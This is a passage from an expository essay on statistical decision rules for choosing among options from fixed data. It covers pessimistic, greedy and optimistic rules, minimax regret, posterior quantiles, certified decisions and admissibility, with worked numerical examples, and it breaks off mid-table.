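| 10 | 0.85 | 20% | 0.044 | 0.44 |
| 102 | 1.645 | 5% | 0.008 | 0.84 |
| 970 | 2.326 | 1% | 0.0013 | 1.26 |

*Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher 2026) reports the same weights from Tetenov's work, about 102 for a 5 percent test and 970 for a 1 percent test. Someone who considers wrongful adoption ten times as bad as wrongful rejection should use an 80 percent lower bound. Unequal weights can justify choosing by a lower bound, but the usual confidence levels require extreme weights.

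### Arguments for and against a stricter threshold

One defence of strict tests is that they deter makers of bad products from seeking approval. In an abstract for a 2012 seminar, Tetenov considers a regulator who relies on trials paid for by people who profit from approval even if their product is harmful. If a trial costs 50 million dollars and approval is worth a billion, a test at the 5 percent level gives the maker of a useless product an expected gain of 50 million, just enough to cover the trial. At any stricter level the maker would lose money on average and stay away. Tetenov shows that setting the test level equal to the ratio of the trial's cost to the value of approval is a minimax rule for the regulator. The argument does not apply to a decision-maker whose data come from a source with no stake in the decision.

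*Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) argues against judging rules by average regret alone. Under the usual minimax-regret rule, a planner who has seen 100 successes and 99 failures would treat everyone. The paper proposes minimising average squared regret instead, which penalises large losses more heavily. The resulting rules treat a fraction of the population, and the fraction grows with the strength of the evidence for treatment. This caution is symmetric between the two treatments, so it does not favour the default.

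A decision-maker who can buy more data has another alternative to a strict threshold. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) applies Tetenov's weights to a two-period experiment. Under the optimal rule, the researcher pays for a second round of data when the first estimate falls between a lower and an upper threshold. This option is not available in an offline problem.

Even unlimited data can leave the sign of μ unclear, for example when the people in a trial differ from those who will receive the treatment. In *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, Yata (2023) derives the exact minimax-regret rule for such problems with normal data. The rule randomises if the range of values that unlimited data would leave open is large relative to the noise, and otherwise adopts or refuses outright. For a school-building programme in Burkina Faso, the rule's decision was not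 to build schools in the next group of villages, so minimax regret does not always favour new options.

Herman Chernoff raised a more basic objection in 1954, which the cemmap slides also mention. Adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the others minimax regret picks. Suppose option A is worth 7 under one of two possible truths and 1 under the other, while option B is worth 2 and 5. The largest regret is 4 for A and 5 for B, so the criterion picks A. If a third option worth −5 and 9 becomes available, A's largest regret rises to 8, B's stays at 5, and the new option's is 12, so the criterion picks B.

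The pessimistic rule can have the same defect when its margins include a correction for the number of options. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, A averages 0.80 over 25 observations, and B averages 0.66 over 100. With two options and a joint error probability of 5 percent, the lower bounds are 0.528 for A and 0.524 for B, so A is chosen. Adding a third option that is clearly worse than both widens the margins and lowers the bounds to 0.514 for A and 0.517 for B, so B is chosen instead. Posterior quantiles avoid this reversal if the priors for the options are independent, because they need no such correction.

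### Many options with unequal amounts of data

With several options, each has an average m_i from n_i observations and a margin w_i = β/√n_i. Xiao and colleagues study every rule that picks the option with the highest

m_i + a·w_i,

for some number a between −1 and 1. Setting a to −1 gives the pessimistic rule, 0 the greedy rule and 1 the optimistic rule.

A short argument limits the regret of all these rules. Let b be the best option and s the chosen one, and suppose every average is within its margin of the true value. Then

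μ_b ≤ m_b + w_b = (m_b + a·w_b) + (1 − a)·w_b ≤ (m_s + a·w_s) + (1 − a)·w_b ≤ μ_s + (1 + a)·w_s + (1 − a)·w_b.

The middle inequality holds because s has the highest score. Subtracting μ_s shows that regret is at most (1 − a)·w_b + (1 + a)·w_s. Both margins are at most β/√n_min, where n_min is the smallest number of observations of any option, so regret is at most 2β/√n_min for any a. If values lie between 0 and 1, the datasets in which a margin fails add at most their probability δ to the average regret. Xiao and colleagues prove a bound of this form, with β proportional to √(ln(k/δ)) for k options.

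No rule can do much better in the worst case. Suppose an informant reveals the exact value of every option except the one with the fewest observations, n_min. The decision-maker then chooses between one uncertain option and a known default. If rewards are normal with standard deviation 1 and n_min is at least 3, the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0.17/√n_min. It can't be smaller without the informant, because extra information never increases it. Xiao and colleagues prove a somewhat higher limit for problems in which many options have similarly few observations, since noise is then more likely to make an inferior option look best.

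The upper and lower limits differ only by a factor of order √(ln(kn)), where n is the total number of observations. Pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules are therefore all nearly minimax optimal. Their worst cases can still differ by a constant factor, which this kind of analysis ignores. The fivefold difference between following an estimate and using a 5 percent test is one such factor. For a finite dataset, a wide pessimistic margin can therefore still lead to high regret.

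### Which datasets favour pessimism

The inequality shows where the rules differ.

| Rule | Regret is at most | The limit is small when |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 2·w_b | the best option has plenty of data |
| Greedy | w_b + w_s | the best and the chosen option both have plenty of data |
| Optimistic | 2·w_s | the chosen option has plenty of data |

The pessimistic rule's regret is at most twice the best option's margin, where the margin is half the width of that option's confidence interval. Xiao and colleagues regard this inequality as folklore and credit a closely related version to Jacob Buckman and colleagues. For the clinic with 20 patients on treatment A and two on treatment B, the margins were 0.27 for A and 0.87 for B. The rule's regret is therefore at most 0.55 if A is the better treatment. If B is better, the limit is 1.74, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed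 1.

The derivation uses only algebra, so it also works with posterior intervals. If the posterior probability that all the values lie within their intervals is 1 − δ, then regret is at most the width of the best option's interval with at least that posterior probability. This guarantee depends on the prior rather than on frequentist coverage.

Xiao and colleagues simulated problems with 100 options to see whether actual regret follows these limits. The pessimistic rule did best when most of the data came from the best option or the tenth best, and the optimistic rule did best when the top option or the top ten had very few observations and all the others had more. With only two options, each of these rules did best in half of the problems.

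Xiao and colleagues gave a random subset of the options many observations and the rest very few. In simulations, the share of problems in which the pessimistic rule had the lowest regret quickly approached 1 as options were added. The optimistic rule has a small regret limit only if the well-observed options are exactly the worst ones, so that no bad option has a wide margin. With ten options, five of them well observed, only one of the 252 possible subsets meets this condition.

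This is a useful argument for pessimism, but it averages over problems and so relies on something like a prior. It assumes that an option's quality is unrelated to how much data there is about it. Pessimism would do even better if people stopped using the worst treatments early, but it could do much worse if the untested options are new designs meant to replace failing ones.

### Why no rule is best for every truth

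Xiao and colleagues prove that, for a fixed dataset, no single rule does nearly as well under every possible truth as the best rule for that truth, even when it is compared only with rules whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum. Rules with a property of this kind do exist in online problems, where the decision-maker keeps collecting data.

Suppose two options have 20 observations each, with normal noise of standard deviation 1, and that one has a true value of 1 and the other 0. The greedy rule picks the wrong option in 0.08 percent of datasets. A rule biased towards option 1 picks it unless its average is at least 0.22 below that of option 2. If option 1 is better, the biased rule errs in only 0.005 percent of datasets, about a fourteenth as often as the greedy rule. If option 2 is better, it errs in 0.7 percent. A rule biased towards option 2 has the opposite pattern, and no single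 rule can match the low error rate that each biased rule has when the option it favours is better. With 100 observations of each option and a bias of 0.1, the greedy rule errs about 210 times as often as a rule biased towards the better option.

The proof uses mirrored pairs of this kind and shows that the ratio of regrets grows without limit as data accumulate. However, the regrets in the example are tiny, and with 100 observations the greedy rule almost never errs. The theorem shows that no rule is best on every problem when rules are compared by regret ratios, but a large ratio between two negligible regrets is no reason to prefer one rule to another.

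### Criteria under which pessimism is optimal

Xiao and colleagues next divide the regret in each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value. They define this difficulty as the smallest average error a good estimator could achieve given the identity of the best option. It is large when the best option has few observations, so regret in those problems counts for less. The pessimistic rule's worst ratio is then at most a constant times √(ln n). The ratios of the greedy and optimistic rules can exceed this by any factor, because these rules can wrongly choose a rarely tried option even when the data on the best option are excellent.

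The weights largely determine this result. Dividing regret by the widest margin among the inferior options would favour the optimistic rule instead, since that rule's regret is at most twice the margin of the option it picks. A decision-maker has a reason to use Xiao and colleagues' weights if they want to forgive failures to discover a good but rarely tried option, but not if they care about regret itself.

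Other theorists had already reported that pessimism is optimal in offline learning. According to Xiao and colleagues, *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, a 2020 paper by Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang, proves that pessimism is minimax optimal when each problem is weighted by the variance that the optimal policy induces. Under this criterion, too, a rule has to meet a lower standard when the data contain little information about the best policy.

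Paria Rashidinejad and colleagues obtained a related result by considering only problems in which the coverage coefficient of the best policy is at most a fixed limit C. Xiao and colleagues instead fix the number of observations of each option and let any option be the best. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) explains that the two results do not contradict each other because of this difference.

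In a choice among single actions, the limit C means that at least a fraction 1/C of the data comes from the best option. With 1,000 observations and C = 4, the best option has about 250 or more. The pessimistic rule's regret is then at most about 2β√(C/n), or 0.13β. Under Xiao and colleagues' assumptions, the best option could have only two observations, and the bound on regret would then be 1.41β. Fixing C is reasonable if the data come from experienced doctors who mostly choose good treatments, but not if a promising treatment has only just become available.

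Sentenac and colleagues report one exception to the optimality result. If the best option supplies more than half of the data, choosing the most frequently used option is enough. This rule ignores the rewards, yet its probability of error falls exponentially with the number of observations. A limit on coverage can therefore reveal so much about which option is best that the decision-maker hardly needs a lower bound.

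Pessimism also protects against doing much worse than current practice. The inequality behind the pessimistic limit applies to every option, not only the best one, so the chosen option falls short of option i by at most 2·w_i. Suppose current practice uses each option in proportion to its share of the data, n_i/n. Averaging the limits with these weights gives a shortfall of at most

2β·(√n_1 + … + √n_k)/n ≤ 2β·√(k/n).

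This limit does not depend on how unevenly the data are spread. The optimistic rule has no comparable limit, because it may pick an option that current practice almost never uses. Sentenac and colleagues argue that this makes pessimism suitable for decisions that will apply only briefly. Optimism works better if the decision-maker can keep learning for a long time, and they propose an algorithm that moves from pessimism to optimism.

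### Lower bounds as certificates for other people

The results so far concern how to choose well. An analyst may also have to tell someone how well the recommended option will perform, and a low worst-case regret does not show this. Opocher stresses that worst-case regret describes a method's average performance over repeated samples, not the recommendation from one particular sample.

Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, propose that an analyst attach a certificate to each recommendation. The certificate is an upper bound on the recommended action's loss that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the truth is. If loss is the negative of value, the certificate is equivalent to a lower confidence bound on the action's value.

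This purpose is a direct reason to choose by the lower bound. Suppose option A has an estimate of 0.9 and a margin of 0.4, while option B has an estimate of 0.8 and a margin of 0.1, and both bounds hold together with 95 percent probability. An analyst can then certify a value of 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B. The pessimistic rule picks the option with the highest lower bound, so the value it certifies is always at least as high as the one certified for the option with the highest estimate. Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues propose a rule of this kind, which Andrews and Chen use as an example. In an application that sends queries to different language models, Andrews and Chen find cases where a model with a lower but more precise estimated payoff gives the better guarantee.

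They also prove that some worst-case choice over a confidence region matches or improves on any certified decision. For any recommendation with a valid certificate, consider the set of truths at which its loss would not exceed the certificate. This set is a confidence region because it contains the actual truth with probability at least 1 − δ. Choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss over this region gives a certificate at least as good as the original.

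The theorem leaves the choice of confidence region open. If an analyst gives every option the same margin, however noisy its estimate, the option with the highest estimate also has the highest lower bound, so the greedy rule can also be a worst-case choice over a valid region. The choice is clearer for a single option with a normal estimate, where Andrews and Chen show that adopting only when the standard one-sided lower bound is positive gives the best certificates of value.

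An analyst can also certify regret, but the recommendation may then differ. With an estimate of 1, a standard error of 1 and δ = 0.05, an analyst who certifies value recommends refusing the option, which guarantees a value of 0. An analyst who certifies regret over the usual two-sided interval recommends adopting it, which guarantees a regret of at most 0.96. The value certificate is more useful to anyone who must answer for losses relative to the default.

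Such a person can also use the certificate without understanding the analysis behind it. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1 and the default is worth 0.6. If the decision-maker adopts a recommendation only when its certified value is at least 0.6, adoption can do worse than the default only when the certificate is wrong. The certificate is wrong at most 5 percent of the time, and the loss is then at most 0.6, so the average value is at least 0.57 whatever the true values are. This guarantee only limits harm. An analyst who always certified a value of 0 would satisfy it, but the decision-maker would then never adopt a recommendation.

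For this purpose, a confidence bound has a clear advantage over a posterior quantile. Andrews and Chen suggest that an analyst could back a certificate by selling insurance before the data arrive. A buyer pays a premium of δ and receives 1 if the certificate proves wrong. If the certificate is a valid confidence bound, no buyer can expect to profit, whatever the buyer knows about the option, but if it is a posterior quantile, a buyer who knows that the analyst's prior is too optimistic can expect to profit. In the earlier example with one normal measurement and a true value two standard deviations below the prior mean, the 5 percent quantile was too high 37 percent of the time, so a premium of 0.05 would buy an expected payment of 0.37.

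## Whether a Bayesian should choose by a low posterior quantile

Even a Bayesian who trusts the posterior completely has a reason not to choose by its low quantile. In expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, a Bayesian should rank options by their average utility over the posterior rather than by a quantile. People who defend the quantile rule either reject one of the theory's axioms or want something other than a high average, such as a figure they can promise.

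### The argument from expected utility

If the posterior describes all the decision-maker's beliefs about the options, the decision-maker maximises expected utility, and utility is proportional to value, then the best option is the one with the highest posterior mean. Petrik and colleagues reach the same result through regret. Expected regret is the expected value of the best option minus the posterior mean of the chosen one, and the choice affects only the second term. On this view, a decision-maker who finds choosing by posterior mean too bold should change the utility function or the prior.

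The premise about proportional utility is the easiest to give up. For someone who is hurt more by a loss than helped by an equal gain, a common utility function is −exp(−cμ), where a larger c means more caution. If the posterior is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, this person picks the option with the highest

m − c·s²/2.

If the posterior is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, its 5 percent quantile is m − 1.645·s. An exponential utility function with risk aversion c instead values the option at m − c·s²/2. The two penalties are equal when c = 3.29/s, so someone who uses the quantile acts as if c were 33 for an option with s = 0.1 and 3.3 for an option with s = 1. No single exponential utility function gives the quantile rule, which penalizes small uncertainties much more heavily than a fixed c does.

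Caution about an uncertain success rate also makes sense only if the option will be used many times. A single patient either recovers or does not, so the expected utility of a treatment depends only on the posterior mean of its recovery rate, whatever the utility function. A service that treats 10,000 patients will see a recovery rate close to the true one, so its uncertainty about that rate is a risk to the total number of recoveries.

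A decision-maker may instead doubt the posterior, but a low quantile is a weak remedy because it comes from the same prior. In the earlier example of one normal measurement, when the prior was too narrow and the true value was well below the prior mean, the 5 percent quantile was above the true value in almost every dataset.

The remaining premise is expected utility. Leonard Savage derived it from axioms about preferences, including the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options have the same payoff in some event, the size of that payoff must not affect the choice between them. The table shows two options that share a payoff x in an event with 2 percent probability.

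| Option | First 4% | Second 4% | Next 2% | Remaining 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 10 | x | 10 |
| G | 5 | 5 | x | 10 |

If x is 10, the 5 percent quantile is 10 for F and 5 for G, so the quantile rule picks F. If x is 0, F has a 6 percent chance of paying 0, so its quantile falls to 0. G's quantile is still 5, so the rule picks G.

This reversal can cost money. Suppose x is 0 and the decision-maker owns F. Paying 1 to exchange it for G raises the quantile from 0 to 4. If the decision-maker then learns that the 2 percent event has not happened, F's chance of paying 0 is only 4.1 percent, so the decision-maker pays another 1 to get F back. Keeping F from the start would have been better in every case. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (2016) warns that preferences without dynamic consistency can lead to such dominated results. *A Smoothed GMM for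 Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) notes that the law of iterated expectations, which allows a mean to be computed in stages, does not hold for quantiles. However, the offline problem has one choice and no later news, so this sequence of exchanges could not occur there.

### The axiomatic case for quantiles

Manski (1986; journal version 1988), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, proposed ranking options by a quantile of their utility. This ranking depends only on the order of outcomes. Taking logarithms, or applying any other increasing function to the values, can change which option has the highest mean but not which has the highest quantile. The rule also respects weak dominance: if one option is at least as likely as another to exceed each level, the rule never ranks it lower. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025)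 points out that expected utility respects weak dominance too, so only the first property distinguishes the quantile rule from expected utility.

Manski did not derive the rule from axioms or claim that it was better than expected utility. He noted as a flaw that the rule can rate two options equally when one is plainly better. Suppose two options are each worth 1 with probability 0.96, and otherwise one is worth −1 and the other −100. Both have a 5 percent quantile of 1, so they tie. Manski suggested breaking such ties by applying further criteria in order.

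*Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) gives five axioms for choosing by a quantile, which do not include the sure-thing principle. Under the central axiom, every option has a pivotal event. Payoffs outside this event can change without affecting the choice, as long as those above the pivotal payoff stay above it and those below stay below. Rostek describes this as "pick a typical outcome and discard the tails" behaviour. She proves that, under a technical condition on the outcomes, a person satisfies the axioms exactly when they maximise some quantile τ of their subjective distribution. If τ is strictly between 0 and 1, the person's choices uniquely determine both τ and their subjective probabilities. A lower τ means more aversion to downside risk, and τ = 0 gives maximin.

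Rostek also cites a 2009 theorem by Chris Chambers, which shows that quantiles are essentially the only rules that respect weak dominance and depend on nothing but the order of outcomes. The case for quantiles therefore depends on whether only the order should count. Using only the order is reasonable for school grades or product ratings, which have no natural unit. It is hard to defend for recovery rates or money, because a decision-maker who knows that losing 100 is far worse than losing 1 would be ignoring how much worse it is. Rostek advises against choosing by quantiles where the spread of outcomes is a concern.

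*Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) gives another argument. Expected utility may not exist when utility is unbounded and its distribution has fat tails, whereas a quantile always exists. Very small datasets can produce such distributions. With two normal measurements of unknown variance, for example, the usual ignorance prior leads to a Cauchy posterior, which has no mean. Its 5 percent quantile is the average of the two measurements minus 6.3 estimated standard errors. The problem does not arise for success rates, which lie between 0 and 1, or for anyone whose utility is bounded.

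### What happens below the quantile

Suppose option A is worth 1 with probability 0.96 and −100 with probability 0.04, and option B is certain to be worth 0.9. At δ = 0.05, the quantile rule prefers A, because the bad outcome has probability below 0.05 and A's quantile is therefore 1. But A's mean is −3.04, and its quantile would still be 1 if the bad outcome were −1,000,000. At δ = 0.03, A's quantile drops to −100 and the rule prefers B, so the choice depends on whether δ is above or below 0.04.

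Conditional value at risk is the mean of the worst share δ of outcomes. If q_u is the posterior quantile at level u,

CVaR_δ = (1/δ)·∫₀^δ q_u du.

The worst 5 percent of A's distribution consists of the 4 percent chance of −100 and a 1 percent chance of 1. Its mean is (0.04 × (−100) + 0.01 × 1)/0.05 = −79.8, compared with 0.9 for B. This tail mean never exceeds the quantile, so it is also a lower bound that holds with posterior probability at least 1 − δ.

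The quantile rule can also penalise spreading a risk. Suppose two treatments independently have A's distribution, and a health service gives each to half its patients. The chance that at least one treatment is bad is 7.8 percent, so the 5 percent quantile falls from 1 for a single treatment to −49.5 for the average of the two, although the tail mean improves from −79.8 to −51.1. In finance, a quantile of losses is called value at risk, and Philippe Artzner and colleagues criticised it for failing to reward diversification in this way. Rostek replies that practitioners usually maximise the mean and use value at risk only as a constraint. A health service that followed this practice would reject A for its low mean.

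The two criteria differ little when the posteriors are normal. The 5 percent tail mean is then m − 2.06·s, which is the 2 percent quantile, so the distinction matters mainly when an option has a small chance of disaster. The tail mean also has drawbacks, because it depends on the part of the posterior where the fewest data are available to correct the prior, and it ignores how good the better outcomes are. It ranks B above an option with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, whose tail mean is −1.2. *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026) describes a wider family, spectral risk measures, which are weighted mixtures of quantiles or tail averages. A decision-maker can choose the weights so that better outcomes also count.

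### High-confidence Bayesian regret

Petrik and colleagues object to the quantile rule because it can lead to high regret. They define high-confidence Bayesian regret as the smallest number ε for which

P( value of the best option − value of the chosen option ≤ ε | D ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Suppose one option is certain to be worth 0 and the posterior for the other is normal with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 1.

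| Criterion | Sure option | Uncertain option |
|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile of value | 0 | −0.445 |
| 95% quantile of regret | 2.845 | 0.445 |
| Expected regret | 1.26 | 0.06 |

The quantile rule picks the sure option and both regret criteria pick the uncertain one, just as maximin and minimax regret led to different choices over a confidence interval. With two options and a normal posterior, picking the option with the higher posterior mean minimizes high-confidence regret, so the greedy rule is the best way to pick a single option by that criterion.

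However, high-confidence regret is also a quantile and has the same defect. In the choice between A and B, A's regret is 0 with probability 0.96 and 100.9 otherwise, so its 95 percent quantile is 0, while the same quantile of B's regret is 0.1. Minimizing this quantile therefore also selects A, and someone who rejected the quantile of value because of this example should reject the quantile of regret too.

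### Minimising an upper bound on regret

With many options, the exact regret is hard to calculate because the maximum of several normal quantities is not normal. Petrik and colleagues derive two upper bounds instead. They allow a mixed choice, which gives each option a share or a probability. For option i, let g_i be the posterior mean of the amount by which it beats the mix, and s_i the standard deviation of that amount. Both bounds have the form

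max over i of ( g_i + ν·s_i ).

The first bound divides the error probability δ equally among the k options, so ν is the 1 − δ/k quantile of a standard normal variable. The second uses a credible region for all the parameters together, so ν² is the 1 − δ quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per unknown parameter. The second bound is tighter when many options depend on few parameters. With four parameters and δ = 0.1, the second ν is 2.79, while the first is 2.33 for ten options and 3.09 for a hundred.

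Their algorithm, BRMOB, takes the smaller ν and finds the mix with the lowest bound. This is a convex problem that standard solvers handle quickly. In optional further rounds, it holds the mix fixed, divides δ among the options less evenly to tighten the bound, and then optimises the mix again. It returns the mix with the lowest bound found.

Mixing lowers regret. If two options have independent posteriors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, choosing either one gives a 95 percent regret of 2.33. An even mix gives 1.39, because its value is always halfway between the values of the two options. The 1.39 applies to the average over the mix, so a health service achieves it by giving each treatment to half its patients. If the service instead chooses one treatment for everyone by a coin toss, that treatment still has a 5 percent chance of falling short of the other by more than 2.33.

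### Why a wide margin can increase regret

Petrik and colleagues' Theorem 5.3 compares the greedy rule with a lower-bound rule that scores each option by its posterior mean minus β standard deviations. One option is certain to be worth 0. The other k − 1 have independent normal posteriors with standard deviation σ and mean βσ, so every option has a lower bound of exactly 0. The theorem assumes that the lower-bound rule breaks this tie in favour of the sure option. Its high-confidence regret is then at least (β + κ)σ, where κ depends on k and δ, while the greedy rule's is at most

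2σ·√(ln(k/δ)).

BRMOB's regret has the same upper limit. As β grows, the means of the uncertain options also grow, so the lower-bound rule loses more by not choosing them.

For ten options and δ = 0.05, κ is 2.23 and the greedy limit is 4.60σ. The theorem therefore proves a difference only when β is above about 2.4, and the ordinary 5 percent quantile has β = 1.645. A direct calculation for that quantile gives a 95 percent regret of 4.18σ for the lower-bound rule and 3.37σ for the greedy rule.

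A small penalty for uncertainty can nevertheless help by this criterion. If the nine uncertain options each had a mean of only 0.5σ, the sure option's 95 percent regret would be 3.03σ, compared with 3.37σ for the greedy choice. Large regrets are more likely with the greedy choice because it might turn out badly when another uncertain option turns out well. The greedy choice's expected regret would still be 0.5σ lower, so a decision-maker who wants the highest average would keep choosing by the posterior mean.

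### Experiments with the greedy rule

Petrik and colleagues tested these rules on simulated problems with normal priors and δ = 0.1, averaging over 100 runs. Some problems had 5 or 50 options, each with its own unknown parameter, and others had up to 100 options that depended on four parameters. BRMOB generally had the lowest regret, especially when the posterior was wide. Its results were weakest when the options far outnumbered the parameters. The greedy rule had much lower regret than FlatOPO, a published lower-bound algorithm.

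FlatOPO's β grows with the number of parameters, from 7.6 for 5 parameters to 24 for 50, whereas the 10 percent quantile of a normal posterior corresponds to a β of only 1.28. The comparison alone therefore shows little about ordinary quantiles. But Petrik and colleagues also tried other values of β and found none for which the lower-bound rule beat the greedy rule.

"Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits" measured regret by sampling from the same posterior that the rules used, so its experiments do not show what happens when the prior is wrong. BRMOB is also designed to reduce this measure of regret. The paper proves a smaller upper bound on regret for BRMOB than the published one for FlatOPO, but says that part of the improvement probably comes from a tighter analysis rather than a better algorithm.

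### When the aim is a guaranteed reward

In an appendix, Petrik and colleagues give the case in which the lower-bound rule is right. If the aim is to maximise the value that the chosen option will exceed with posterior probability 1 − δ, and the posterior is normal, picking the option with the highest quantile is exactly optimal among single options. They describe this as minimising regret relative to 0. The two sides therefore disagree about whether to measure regret against a fixed level or against the best option in hindsight.

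A decision-maker with a fixed target can more directly choose the option most likely to exceed it, a rule Manski also studied under the name "utility mass". This rule maximises expected utility when utility is 1 above the target and 0 otherwise. Between the sure 0 and the uncertain option with mean 1.2, it picks the sure option if the target is just below 0. If the target is 0.5, it picks the uncertain option, which has a 76 percent chance of exceeding it. The quantile rule suits someone who has to set the target, such as a manager who wants to promise the highest figure that has a 95 percent chance of being met.

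### When learning continues after the choice

A decision-maker who can keep learning has to consider what each choice will reveal. If the lower-bound rule picks the sure option, the decision-maker learns nothing about the uncertain one, so the rule makes the same choice in every later round. In the example, the expected loss is 1.26 per round. The greedy rule can have the same problem. If the uncertain option's posterior mean were −0.2, the greedy rule would never try that option, despite its 42 percent chance of being better.

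Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, avoids this. In each round the decision-maker draws one set of values from the posterior and takes the option that is best in that draw. The probability of choosing each option therefore equals the posterior probability that it is best. With a posterior mean of 1.2, the decision-maker chooses the uncertain option 88 percent of the time. The expected regret in the first round is 0.19, compared with 0.06 for the greedy rule. There is no reason to sample for a single choice, because only later rounds can use the information gained by sampling.

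*Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that learns first from logged data and then from live trials. It proves that the pessimistic rule's total regret can grow in proportion to the number of live steps. An optimistic rule can do badly at the first live step, however much logged data there is. Posterior sampling avoids both problems, because the sampled action and the best action have the same distribution given the data. If the logged data cover the probable best actions well, they also cover the sampled ones well.

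In problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the limit on posterior sampling's average regret is proportional to

√(N/C + T) − √(N/C),

where N is the amount of logged data and C is a coverage coefficient averaged over the posterior. If N/C is 10,000, this expression is 0.5 after 100 live steps, compared with 10 for an agent with no logged data. After 10,000 steps it is 41, compared with 100. These limits average over the prior, so they do not protect an agent whose prior is wrong.

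In Hu and colleagues' simulated test with options that succeed or fail, posterior sampling did as well as the pessimistic rule at first and as well as the optimistic rule later. Rules that gradually changed the bonus from pessimistic to optimistic did badly. Sentenac and colleagues' algorithm also moves from pessimism to optimism, but Hu and colleagues tested only simple schedules for this change, so their result is not direct evidence against that algorithm.

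For larger problems, Hu and colleagues built BOORL, which trains several policies on random subsets of the logged data and then picks among them at random, favouring those with higher estimated values. In 21 simulated control tasks, its scores rose by a total of 698 points over 200,000 live steps, compared with 392 for the best of the three rival methods in that comparison. But BOORL still uses a pessimistic algorithm for offline training because, according to Hu and colleagues, plain posterior sampling loses its worst-case guarantees in that phase and can perform poorly.

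Posterior sampling also does not account for how bad an option might be. Between A and B, it would pick A 96 percent of the time in the first round. If one trial reveals A's value, trying A has a 4 percent chance of losing 100.9 once, relative to B, and a 96 percent chance of gaining 0.1 in every round. The trial is worthwhile on average only if there are at least 43 rounds and the decision-maker can survive the loss.

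## Which pessimistic rules are admissible

A rule's performance at a given truth is the average value of the option it chooses over repeated datasets. A rule is inadmissible if another rule does at least as well at every truth and better at some, and admissible otherwise. A Bayesian and a frequentist should both reject inadmissible rules, even if they disagree about which truths should count most when comparing two rules.

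*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) calls admissibility a minimal but compelling requirement for a good rule. For normal data, the standard pessimistic rules based on confidence bounds or posterior quantiles are admissible, but so are some very bad rules.

### Wald's complete class theorem

Wald (1947) linked admissibility to priors in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*. A Bayes rule has the highest average value over some prior, so it picks the option with the highest posterior mean. Wald proved under fairly weak conditions that for any other rule, some Bayes rule does at least as well whatever the truth is.

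*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) explains the theorem with a geometric argument. Suppose an option is worth either 1 or −1, and each rule is a point whose coordinates are its average values in the two cases. Randomising between two rules gives any point on the line between them, so the points fill a convex region. An admissible rule must lie on the region's upper right edge, because otherwise another rule would do better. A straight line can touch the region at that point without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives the prior odds for which the rule is best.

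For example, suppose the default is worth 0 and the decision-maker sees one measurement x of the option's value, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. Adopting the option only if x exceeds 1.645 is the best rule for someone who thinks the odds are 27 to 1 that the option is bad. A person can use this threshold without holding that belief or having any prior.

Conversely, a rule is admissible if it is the only best rule for some prior. A rival that did at least as well at every truth would have at least as high an average over that prior, so it would also be a best rule. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) notes that a Bayes rule can be inadmissible if it is not unique. For example, if a prior assigns probability 1 to an option being worth exactly 0, every rule has an average value of 0, so every rule is Bayes, including the inadmissible ones. *Bayes with No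 Shame* (2026) shows that when there are finitely many truths and the prior gives each a positive probability, every Bayes rule is admissible.

The link between admissible rules and Bayes rules weakens when there are infinitely many possible truths. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) reviews conditions that restore it. Wald's results require the set of possible truths to be compact, which for a single number means closed and bounded. This condition fails for a normal mean that could be any real number. Admissible rules then need not be Bayes for any prior, though under some regularity conditions they are limits of Bayes rules.

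### One option against a default

For a single option with normal data, a more specific theorem from Karlin and Rubin's *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio* (1956) determines which rules are admissible. It applies when a higher observation always favours higher parameter values over lower ones, as with normal, binomial and Poisson data. For a choice between adopting and refusing, the theorem implies that we need to consider only threshold rules, which adopt the option when the observation is high enough.

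For normal data, any rule can be compared with the threshold rule that adopts equally often when μ = 0. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, implies that no rule with that adoption rate at 0 adopts more often than the threshold rule when μ is positive, or less often when μ is negative. The threshold rule is therefore at least as good at every μ. If the original rule is not a threshold rule, the threshold rule is better at every μ except 0.

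No threshold rule dominates another, because raising the threshold reduces wrongful adoptions but increases wrongful refusals. Each threshold t is also the unique best rule under some proper prior, such as a normal prior with mean −t and standard deviation s, where s is the standard error of the estimate x. The posterior mean is then (x − t)/2, which is positive exactly when x exceeds t.

A confidence-bound rule and a posterior-quantile rule are both threshold rules. With s = 1, the 95 percent lower confidence bound is positive if x is above 1.645. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the 5 percent posterior quantile is positive if x is above 2.326. If the true value is 1, the first rule adopts 26 percent of the time and the second 9 percent. If the true value is −1, the rates are 0.4 and 0.04 percent. Neither rule is preferable on grounds of admissibility, so choosing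 between them requires a further judgment, such as Tetenov's weights on the two kinds of mistake.

In *Admissible treatment rules for a risk-averse planner with experimental data*, Manski and Tetenov study a new treatment that either succeeds or fails and a status quo with a known success rate. If the status quo's success rate is 0.8 and the new treatment has been tried on 20 patients, the four lower bounds computed earlier for 20 successes in 20 trials lead to three different rules.

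| Lower bound must exceed 0.8 | Successes needed out of 20 |
|---|---|
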